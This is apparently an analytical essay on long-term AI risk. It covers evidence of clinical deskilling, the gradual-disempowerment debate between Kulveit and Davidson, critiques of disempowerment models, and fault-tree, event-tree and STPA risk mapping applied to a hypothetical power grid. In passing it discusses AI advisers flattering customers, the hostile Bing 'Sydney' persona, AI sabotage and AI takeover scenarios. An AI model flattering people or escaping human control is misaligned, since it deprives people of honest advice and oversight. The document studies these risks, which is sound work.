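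*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors in Japan. Those who had been good at finding adenomas kept getting better at finding them without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve or decline over such a long period for reasons other than AI, so the extra practice could have hidden some deskilling.

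Training with AI may even build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the other group in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because the software's frequent alerts during training had made them more thorough. With only six doctors in the study, the three who trained with AI may simply have been better, even though the difference looks very reliable across 6,000 patients.

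The medical evidence for deskilling is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one.

Even if that study is right, AI could still be worth using. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, detection rose by 4 percentage points where AI was available, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. If AI raises detection by 4 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, patients benefit overall as long as the software works more than 60 percent of the time. A hospital that lost its AI could also postpone most routine colonoscopies for a few weeks. Work in intensive care and grid control rooms can't be postponed, so a similar loss of skill there would matter far more, but the colonoscopy studies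 can't show whether it happens in those settings.

Experiments outside medicine have mostly tested people who were still learning:

- In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people solved fraction problems. Those with AI help did better at first, but did worse than the others once they lost it.
- *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI were worse at understanding and debugging code, especially if they used it passively, and were not significantly more efficient.
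- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask, so this isn't good evidence that AI harmed them. But the AI users had also done better with help than they later did alone, so an employer who sees only assisted work may overestimate what staff can do in an outage.

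Recovery is threatened more by people never having learned a skill than by their being out of practice. An experienced doctor might regain lost ability within weeks, but training a new one takes years. How people use AI probably matters a great deal. Software that marks a polyp shows a trainee what to look for, while a chatbot that supplies the answer can remove the need to think about the problem.

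van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter about the Polish study, argue that some loss of skill is harmless. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. This becomes unsafe only if the institution doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the tool fails. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. In their reply, three of the Polish study's authors called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

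### From collapse to permanent loss

Even if all four premises are true, the collapse they lead to may be temporary. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent. Most countries recovered from the worst of the pandemic within a few years, partly because they could share vaccines and knowledge.

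Sienicki and Sienicki list the steps a full argument would have to cover. An AI-related hazard must cause real damage, the damage must spread widely, and attempts to stop it must fail. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation, which becomes existential only if preservation or recovery also fails. Some of these steps can happen together. In the invented blackout, engineers restart the grid, so the chain ends before the last step.

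What has to fail at the last step depends on the outcome:

- For extinction, the disaster has to defeat every attempt to adapt, wherever people live. A financial collapse or a regional war wouldn't do this. Even if the survivors could no longer have children, humanity would not yet be extinct, and predicting that it would become so requires further assumptions about biology and technology.
- For an irreversible collapse, the survivors have to lose the ability to rebuild any civilisation with a viable future. It needn't have today's institutions or technology, so the permanent loss of advanced chip factories would not be enough.
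- For permanent disempowerment, people have to lose not only real influence but also every realistic way of getting it back. Delegation isn't enough by itself, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the institutions that rely on it.

These barriers make existential catastrophe much less likely than severe disruption, but they may not be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. A bankrupt government that nobody trusts, for example, might fail both to contain a disaster and to recover from it. Harms that weaken such institutions would weaken several barriers at once, which is the best argument for taking the accumulative hypothesis seriously.

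### Can institutions adapt in time?

The main reason for optimism is that institutions learn from failures. Examples are the Texas rules for data centres and the trading halts introduced after the flash crash. Regulators only had to respond to the exact problem, not foresee it. AI could also help them notice problems and write rules faster.

But adaptation takes time and spare capacity. The earlier calculation assumed that people repair half of the existing damage each year, however much there is. A regulator with a fixed number of staff can't do that. Suppose it can work on two major reforms at a time, and each takes three years. If AI creates one problem a year that needs such a reform, the regulator will have solved only ten of the 15 problems after 15 years. If it had enough staff to work on three reforms at a time, it could keep up.

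Societies have adapted best to failures that were visible, affected one industry and had an obvious regulator. That record is less reassuring about several problems at once, or about a slow loss of reserves that causes no alarm. Governments can hire staff and build up reserves before they need them. But spare capacity looks like waste in quiet years, which is why the invented region lost its reserve power stations.

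## Gradual disempowerment: the argument and the objections

*Gradual disempowerment* is a slow and possibly permanent loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It could happen without any alarm and, unlike the collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, it needs no final shock. People might stay healthy and rich while it happened.

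Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the best-known case that this could happen. They don't assume that any AI system schemes for power, or that AI suddenly becomes much more capable. Their argument rests on six premises:

1. AI becomes a competitive substitute for people in most of the roles that keep a society running.
2. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and participation.
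3. Votes and consumer choice are too weak to replace that need once it has gone.
4. Competition punishes companies and states that hold back from replacing people.
5. When people lose influence in one part of society, they become weaker in the others.
6. Past some point, people can't get their influence back.

If all six are true, humanity could permanently lose control of its future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could follow, because people would have to compete with AI for land, energy and raw materials.

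The most original premise is that institutions serve people because they need people. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could do without them. They acknowledge that states have committed genocide and markets have traded slaves, but argue that even the worst regimes needed human workers and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat the population as a whole and still survive.

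*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that institutions may already serve people less well than the argument assumes, in which case reforms that rely on those institutions may fail. This is a good objection to the reforms, but it hardly reduces the danger. If institutions often serve people badly while they need them, there is little reason to expect institutions to serve people better once they no longer need them.

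### The economy, culture and the state

Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and most of them get their money by working. Companies therefore mostly make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. An AI system that can do almost any mental task might leave them no other work to move to.

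A company that needs 100 more accountants has to find and train them, but it can copy an AI accountant for the cost of the computing. It also pays no payroll tax on the copies. Students who expect AI to take over accountancy will study something else, which leaves companies even more dependent on AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks wealthy.

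In culture, the need for living believers has limited the damage that bad ideas can do. A movement that told its members to stop growing food, for example, would soon die out. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea without any healthy human believers, and could test thousands of versions of a message to find the most persuasive. Societies took years to learn how to handle spam and online propaganda, and they might have much less time to adapt to each new kind of manipulation.

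Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of instructions could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies. But the example only partly supports the argument, because Sydney spread mainly through people who found it entertaining.

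Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Soldiers can also refuse orders to fire on a crowd. A government that used AI for policing and administration, and got most of its taxes from AI companies, would lose these reasons to treat citizens well. Elections might continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

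Citizens would still have the vote, but they would have less power to make a government respect it. Suppose a country gets 80 percent of its tax revenue from workers and 20 percent from AI companies. A general strike that halves the workers' taxes costs the government 40 percent of its revenue. If the proportions are reversed, the same strike costs it 10 percent, and most of the economy keeps running.

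### A loop through all three

In one hypothetical case, a delivery company replaces its dispatchers with AI and cuts its prices, and its competitors have to do the same. The owners now have more money and the dispatchers have less. The companies spend some of their profits on lobbying against a rule that requires human staff. The government, which increasingly depends on the companies' taxes, drops the rule and starts using AI in its own offices.

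To justify the change, the government runs campaigns and school lessons on how fair and competent AI is. People who spend their evenings talking to AI companions find this easy to believe. They begin to prefer AI doctors and teachers to human ones, so more money and work go to AI companies, which can then afford more lobbying.

Attempts to break the loop may shift the problem elsewhere. If the state pays the dispatchers an income, they escape poverty but come to rely on a government that no longer depends on them.

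However, a self-reinforcing loop doesn't necessarily grow without limit. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and as a result lose 5 points of political influence. That leads to a loss of 4 points of cultural influence, which in turn leads to a further loss of 3.6 points of economic influence. Each trip around the loop adds 0.36 times the previous economic loss, so the total levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.36), or about 15.6 points. As with the cascades of failures described earlier, the loss grows without limit only if that factor is at least 1.

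Kulveit and colleagues describe many such links but don't measure their strength. The links can also work in people's favour, since voters who still control the state can tax companies and pay for independent media. Losses in one domain could therefore worsen losses in the others without leaving people powerless.

### How far the oil-state comparison goes

The closest real example is the *rentier state*, a government funded by income from a resource such as oil rather than by its citizens' taxes. It can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less influence over it.

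*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on taxing AI, uses the same comparison. It claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their citizens are a better example of relative disempowerment, since many live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed.

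Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it did. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that an effect appears from the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy may depend largely on who receives the income from it. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies can move their profits to countries with low taxes, which is harder to do with profits from an oil field. A government that can't tax AI companies may go bankrupt, but it won't become independent of its citizens.

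Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the 1960s, and it still is. Many countries would likewise already have working courts and parliaments when advanced AI arrives, so their prospects are better than those of states that developed while dependent on oil revenue.

In another respect, the comparison with oil understates the danger. A government funded by oil still needs human police officers, who can refuse orders, whereas AI might provide both the money and the policing.

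The comparison with oil states also suggests only that most people could become politically unimportant while a few remain firmly in charge. Saudi citizens, for example, have little influence over their government, but the royal family has a great deal. The comparison doesn't show whether everyone could lose power.

### Could people own or tax the machines?

Tom Davidson set out the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages may disappear but not that humanity would lose its economic power. People own the companies and the machines, so income that used to go to workers would go to owners, who could use AI to invest it well. If AI systems earned wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, which would leave them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their earnings at more than 50 percent.

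Ownership is very unequal, so this could still leave most people powerless. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that AI that replaces labour would make existing powers "more effective and entrenched". Davidson agrees that economic power would become concentrated, and suggests the state could tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns.

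Taxes on work could not pay for this. Irwin and colleagues cite a model in which the most that such taxes can raise, as a share of GDP, is

L / (1 + εL)

where L is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 percent of GDP when L is 60 percent, but only 18 percent when L is 20 percent.

Irwin and colleagues instead propose a *token tax*, a surcharge on the use of AI models. (AI companies often charge by the token, a small piece of text.) At a rate of 10 percent, a customer would pay ten cents of tax on each dollar of use. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass it before losing the incentive, though they acknowledge that collecting it from people who run models on their own machines is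 an unsolved problem.

In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that all of this makes people more dependent on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That's true, but a worker who loses their savings can earn more money, while someone who lives on a dividend and has no useful skills can't.

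Owners could also lose influence without anyone taking their property. Suppose a household's investments grow by 5 percent a year while the whole economy, driven by AI, grows by 30 percent. After 20 years the household is about 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen to 1.4 percent of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who began the Industrial Revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were people too, and for humanity as a whole to lose its share, the faster-growing wealth would have to belong to AI systems, or to companies that no longer answered to their human owners.

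### Would honest advisers prevent it?

Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were trustworthy. They would have superhuman AI advisers to warn them in time. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier to reach agreements and keep them. This is an objection to the premise about competition, since people who see where a race leads can agree to slow down.

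Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people control such institutions, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it. The British government acts in the king's name, but the king decides almost nothing. A finance ministry's AI might likewise serve the ministry rather than the minister.

Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. Later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to Charles and James. On this view, the example fits a violent AI takeover better than a gradual loss of power.

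Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side, a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling models that give accurate but unwelcome answers, and eventually have no honest advisers themselves. Countries can't reach an agreement because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its systems.

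Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely. Companies need AI to be accurate wherever customers can check its answers, and that accuracy may carry over to other questions.

Even honest advice may not be enough if the people who receive it can't agree on what to do. PHP's developers suspected for two years that PHP had a serious flaw, and they still couldn't agree on how to fix it. World leaders would have to agree on what each of them gives up, with much more at stake.

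### Could people wait and fix it later?

A gradual loss of influence would leave time to react, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might not. Davidson therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, when people will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help.

The early stages of gradual disempowerment may be pleasant. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Someone who tracked only wages would therefore see no sign of trouble until shortly before the collapse.

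The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes a similar sequence in *Gradual disempowerment*. The first companies and politicians to rely on AI do better than their rivals. Later, a board overrules its AI and the share price plunges, because the AI's strategy was better. Officials find that they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. People notice only afterwards that the systems are optimising for measures of success that don't quite match what is good for them.

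*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns of the same problem in armed forces, where people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment so researchers can look for trends.

Davidson's advice makes sense for remedies that depend on details nobody knows yet, such as the right tax rate for AI. It makes less sense for legal rights and for records of who makes which decisions. People can secure both now, while companies and governments still need people, and nobody can later collect records that were never made.

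### When giving up control is a good thing

Davidson also rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, arguing that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a truly aligned AI that was better in all these respects might get them more of what they want. Davidson compares insisting on human decisions in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make important decisions.

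Kulveit replies by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI serves the state, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president, the country moves from a republic towards a personal dictatorship. Calling the AI "aligned" doesn't specify which of these outcomes people would get, or whether they would want either.

80,000 Hours accepts that people might flourish in a society run by benevolent AI, or might decide to leave the future to AI systems they considered worthy successors. The danger is that people give up control without meaning to, in a way few would endorse.

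Whether people can change their minds probably matters more than how much they delegate. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the operation, but they chose the surgeon and can choose another next time. If no other surgeon existed and the hospital no longer needed the patient's consent, the same operation would be much more worrying.

### Ten times less likely than what?

Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which every human loses power even after people solve the technical problem of aligning AI, but guesses that these are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". This is a rough personal judgement that Davidson made after a couple of days with the paper.

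The figure does not cover a gradual process that disempowers almost everyone but leaves a small elite in charge. Davidson finds this outcome much more plausible and counts it as power concentration. For anyone outside the elite, it could feel much the same as everyone losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but note that the score doesn't show how influence is distributed. A world with one all-powerful dictator could score near 1 if one powerful human is enough for a high score, or near 0 if the score describes the average person.

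Kulveit rejected the claim that convincing versions of the argument depend on either misaligned AI or power concentration. By a common definition, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen with such AI. It could not happen if "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity would want after careful reflection, but that is a far more demanding standard.

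Davidson replied that if AI met even the common definition, gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying than power-seeking AI. The two sides therefore disagree about the facts as well as the definition. Davidson also doubts that AI could remain slightly misaligned for long, arguing that millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human, would either finish aligning it or fail for a reason such as deliberate sabotage, which is the more familiar danger.

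The estimate weakens the case for treating the disempowerment of all humans as a separate danger. But it is no reason to worry less about the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because Davidson thinks much the same process could leave a few people with nearly all the power.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. Both describe feedback loops that make things worse but none that slow the process down, and Jedlička thinks this treats people as spectators.

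Workers have fought back against new technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different approaches to AI. The European Union has strong traditions of job protection and market regulation, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over AI and what people hear about it, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. A global and permanent loss of human influence would have to happen despite all these differences.

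The paper's main new idea is the *social singularity*, the point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI change society enough to redirect AI development. Expectations can change outcomes, as when a bank fails because its customers believe it will. A forecast of disempowerment could prevent disempowerment by frightening people into action.

This criticism defeats any forecast of a smooth decline, but Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that decline is inevitable. They say people can still intervene, and they propose taxes, limits on AI autonomy and stronger democratic processes. However, they say little about revolt, except that AI would help governments predict and suppress it. Their argument therefore needs the further premise that resistance fails or comes too late. That premise is far from certain, so adding it makes the conclusion less likely.

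But the historical examples also show when resistance works. The Luddites lost, and Irwin and colleagues describe how British wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker grew rapidly. Workers eventually found new jobs in the factories, which still needed them. The Hollywood strike hurt the studios because they needed scripts, and it would have hurt much less if AI could have written good ones. People therefore have the best chance of resisting successfully before AI can replace them in most roles, but they may also see the least reason to resist then.

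Differences between countries offer some protection, but competition could weaken it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the countries whose people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies.

Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. The critique therefore limits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues but does not refute it. It also adds a danger they largely leave out, which is that a violent struggle over AI could do great harm whoever won.

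### A model that puts dates on the decline

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to calculate how long people have. *Policy myopia* is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow dangers. The model has three main variables:

- C is human capacity, meaning how well institutions can challenge and change what AI recommends.
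- D is delegation, the share of decisions about resources that AI makes without human deliberation.
- S is salience, meaning how much AI-driven media amplify whatever is most alarming.

A rise in S leads institutions to delegate more decisions so that they can react quickly. Delegation reduces C, and weaker institutions then delegate even more. The model calculates C for each year as

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

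where U is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 if people use it. With complete delegation and no use, people lose 17 percent of their remaining capacity every year. Half is gone in less than four years, and about 94 percent after 15.

Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years with these rates, 40 to 50 with slower ones and 8 to 12 with faster ones. Because the outcome is the same each time, Sahoo concludes that the threshold is not an artefact of the chosen rates.

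But nothing in the equation can make C rise. If institutions delegate even 1 percent of decisions every year, C eventually falls towards zero. The equation leaves out training, hiring and reform, so this decline is an assumption rather than a result. If institutions also rebuilt a tenth of their lost capacity every year, then with complete delegation and no use, C would level off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.17), or about 37 percent. That might or might not be enough.

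The erosion rates are also doubtful. Sahoo chose them from research on subjects as different as outsourced manufacturing, privatised prisons, Pentagon contracting and human memory. One source cited for rapid skill loss is an article called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". Sahoo also cites skill losses of 5 to 20 percent a month and converts them to 8 to 12 percent a year, but a loss of 10 percent a month compounds to 72 percent a year.

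Sahoo tests the model against the US federal budget and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo also reports that prevention fell from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007. Even a real fall would not show how AI affects institutions, because AI could not have made these spending decisions for most of that period.

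Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain and that real institutions sometimes change suddenly. The dates show how long a quantity takes to shrink at the rates Sahoo picked if nothing can replenish it, so they should not be read as forecasts.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) has a better-designed model, because it lets people learn as well as forget. The model predicts a sudden loss of human ability once AI capability passes about 0.85 on its scale, and suggests that doing 20 percent of tasks without AI would preserve most of that ability. Occasional AI failures even help in the model, because they force people to practise.

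The sudden loss of skill in the model depends on the assumption that people need existing ability to learn. Under that assumption, a society that has completely forgotten a skill can't recover it. If people could relearn from books or AI teachers, recovery would be possible, though it might be slow. The evidence of lost skill cited with the model includes the disputed Polish colonoscopy study.

### Early evidence on work and government

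If AI were already replacing people across the economy, labour's share of income should be falling. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that it has been around 60 percent of US GDP for more than a century, but their data end before 2025. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that labour's share of output in nonfarm businesses was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

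That seems to be only weak support for the argument. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not a decline. The bureau's measure has been falling since about 2000, long before AI could do much office work, so most of the decline must have other causes. Irwin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which AI seemed to hurt early-career workers but not experienced ones. This could be an early sign of replacement, though it concerns only some jobs.

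Economic theory can show what would follow if AI replaced people, but not whether it will. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work, and finds that labour's share of GDP approaches zero while wages approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that most economic models of such a world are irrelevant or misleading because they assume that society's basic structure stays the same. This objection is a reason for caution about pessimistic models as well as optimistic ones.

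Labour's share is also an imperfect measure of how much an economy needs people. Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which growth depends on, from *supplementary* work, which it doesn't. People who did only 5 percent of all work would have great bargaining power if everything stopped without it, and much more than if they earned half of all income from work that nobody really needed.

Labour's share could fail to reflect the loss of influence at all. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. In such a team, a manager might keep their salary while the AI made the decisions, so labour's share would not change even though the manager had lost most of their influence.

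The evidence on government decisions is even more limited. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, but the list mixes minor office tools with systems that affect people's rights, and it doesn't show how often officials overrule the systems. In September 2025, Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement. The appointment was largely symbolic, since the prime minister remained legally responsible for Diella.

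Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge an AI system's recommendations. That would come closer to testing whether governments still depend on human judgement. But if officials reject fewer recommendations every year, the AI may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. To find out which, somebody would have to decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's recommendations.

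## Mapping pathways that tests of a single model miss

Testing an AI system can't show whether officials still check its recommendations, because that depends on the office they work in. The same is true of most of the conditions in a compound pathway. To find such a pathway before it does harm, somebody has to map how the AI connects to everything around it.

### What a test of one model measures

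Developers usually test what a model can do and how it tends to behave before releasing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that the leading companies' tests concentrate on dangerous autonomy and help with weapons and cyberattacks. These tests are useful against direct harm and misuse. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ability is only a source of risk, because the harm also depends on people, targets and defences. A test can show that an ability exists, but not how likely it is to be used or how much damage would follow.

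Suppose four electricity operators supply neighbouring areas. Each buys demand forecasts from a different company, and all four companies built their products on the same base model. On the coldest evening of each winter, each forecast has a 5 percent chance of being far too low. If one operator runs short, the other three can cover the gap, but if two or more do, the region needs its emergency reserve.

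If the four forecasts were wrong independently, the chance that at least two were too low on that evening would be 1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 1.4 percent. But if 4 of the 5 percentage points come from a weakness in the base model, which was trained on data from winters when few homes had electric heating, all four forecasts fail together and the chance of a regional shortage is about 4 percent.

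As with the hospital's three prescription checks, a test of any one forecast would find the same 5 percent in both cases, however many operators used the base model. It would not show how many organisations use the model, what they use it for, what they would fall back on, or what else their systems connect to. The developer may know the four forecasting companies but not the operators. The operators know their own reserves, but they probably don't know whose model their neighbours rely on.

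Tests of the model can still help, since a developer who tried it on winters with a lot of electric heating might find the weakness and fix it. But Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that evaluations cover a limited set of scenarios chosen in advance, so someone would first have to think of including electric heating in the tests.

### Working back from the blackout

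A *fault tree* starts with a harm and works back to its causes. The first large study to use the method was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident down into smaller events and combined their probabilities. For the four operators, the steps are:

1. Choose the harm, which here is a blackout across the region.
2. Ask what would have to be true just before it. There must be a regional shortage, the reserve must be too thin to cover it, and staff must override the forecast too late. (To override it, they pay factories to cut their use of electricity, which takes an hour.)
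3. Ask the same about each of those events. A regional shortage occurs if the shared weakness makes all four forecasts too low, or if two or more forecasts go wrong separately.
4. Stop at events whose probability somebody can estimate.

The analyst then lists the *minimal cut sets*, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm if they all occur. This tree has seven. One consists of the shared error, the thin reserve and the late override. Each of the other six replaces the shared error with separate errors at a different pair of the four operators.

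Suppose the reserve is too thin in 30 percent of regional shortages, and staff are then too late half the time. The first cut set has a probability of 0.04 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent each winter, about one blackout in 170 winters. The other six together add only about 0.01 percent. An analyst who didn't know about the shared base model would draw only those six, treat all the errors as independent, and get 0.014 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.2 percent, which is a third of the real risk.

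Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier failures. Staff who doubt their forecast might phone a neighbouring operator, which usually helps, but when all four forecasts are wrong, the neighbour sees the same reassuring forecast. Estimating the override's reliability from records of how staff handled ordinary errors would therefore overstate it.

A fault tree also covers only the causes of the harm at the top. An analyst who started from "blackout" would have no reason to look at the diesel supply for hospitals' backup generators.

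### Working forward from the error

An *event tree* starts with one event and follows what happens as each barrier works or fails. For example, if the reserve covers the shortage in 700 of 1,000 shared forecast errors, and staff act in time in 150 of the remaining 300, the other 150 end in a blackout. If engineers restart the grid within a day in 120 of those blackouts, the outage lasts longer in the other 30, and the analyst can go on to ask how long hospitals can run on their generators.

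Working forward can therefore reveal harms that nobody thought to put at the top of a fault tree. It also draws attention to near misses. A shared error occurs about once in 25 winters, and 85 percent of these errors end without a blackout. An operator that investigates only blackouts would miss most of the evidence that its barriers are weak.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how the nuclear industry combines the two kinds of tree. But an event tree follows only one starting event, so a storm that cuts a transmission line needs a separate tree. It also runs in one direction, so it misses the loops that many compound pathways contain. For example, ten years of good forecasts might persuade the operators to shrink the reserve, and a tree that starts on a cold evening would not show that.

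Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on other events, handle dependence better. But Jackson and colleagues note that standard ones can't contain loops either.

### Which barrier helps most

Once the map has numbers, the operators can compare remedies:

| Change | Regional shortage | Reserve too thin | Override too late | Blackout each winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
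| None | 4% | 30% | 50% | 0.60% |
| Base model errs half as often | 2% | 30% | 50% | 0.30% |
| Four unrelated base models | 1.4% | 30% | 50% | 0.21% |
| Larger reserve | 4% | 10% | 50% | 0.20% |
| Independent alarm | 4% | 30% | 10% | 0.12% |

The alarm is a simple program, without AI, that warns staff when actual demand runs above the forecast. Because the probabilities multiply, reducing any barrier's failure rate reduces the risk by the same proportion. The alarm reduces the risk most because it removes four fifths of the late overrides, and no other change removes as large a share of any failure.

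The barrier most worth adding may differ from the one most worth keeping. The risk would rise from 0.6 to 2 percent if the region abolished its reserve, but only to 1.2 percent if staff could never override the forecast.

The base model's developer would naturally respond by improving the model, but better forecasts could lead to a smaller reserve, as in the hypothetical blackout. If the reserve were then too thin 60 percent of the time, the risk would again be 0.6 percent (0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5).

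### Looking for trouble where nothing fails

Both kinds of tree are built mainly from failures, but parts that each do their job can still cause trouble together. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with a security device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferries came to a standstill because nobody could drive off until enough tow trucks arrived.

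They argue that the older methods work only under certain assumptions. The parts must operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together, there must be no feedback loops, and it must be enough to examine interactions two at a time. Their alternative is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps, which the four operators could apply as follows:

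1. Define the purpose. The loss to prevent is people going without electricity. The hazard is a state in which demand exceeds the supply that operators can call on in time.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The regulator sets rules for the operators, the operators give orders to power stations and factories, and the forecasts inform the operators.
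3. Look for unsafe orders. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four types. An operator might fail to start a slow power station, or sell spare power that the region needs. It might tell factories to cut their use too late, or let them start again too soon.
4. Ask how each unsafe order could come about. Staff might wait because all four forecasts agree, since nobody has told them that the forecasts share a base model. Or the order might need the signature of a manager who goes home at six.

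This kind of analysis could uncover a problem that the trees above left out. Suppose four operators each keep 500 megawatts spare, and each plans to borrow the other three's 1,500 in an emergency. Each plan works if only one operator needs help. On the coldest evening all four may need it, and they have promised the same megawatts to one another. This can happen even when all the equipment works and the forecasts are right. The remedy is a rule that an operator may count on a neighbour's power only if the neighbour has set it aside.

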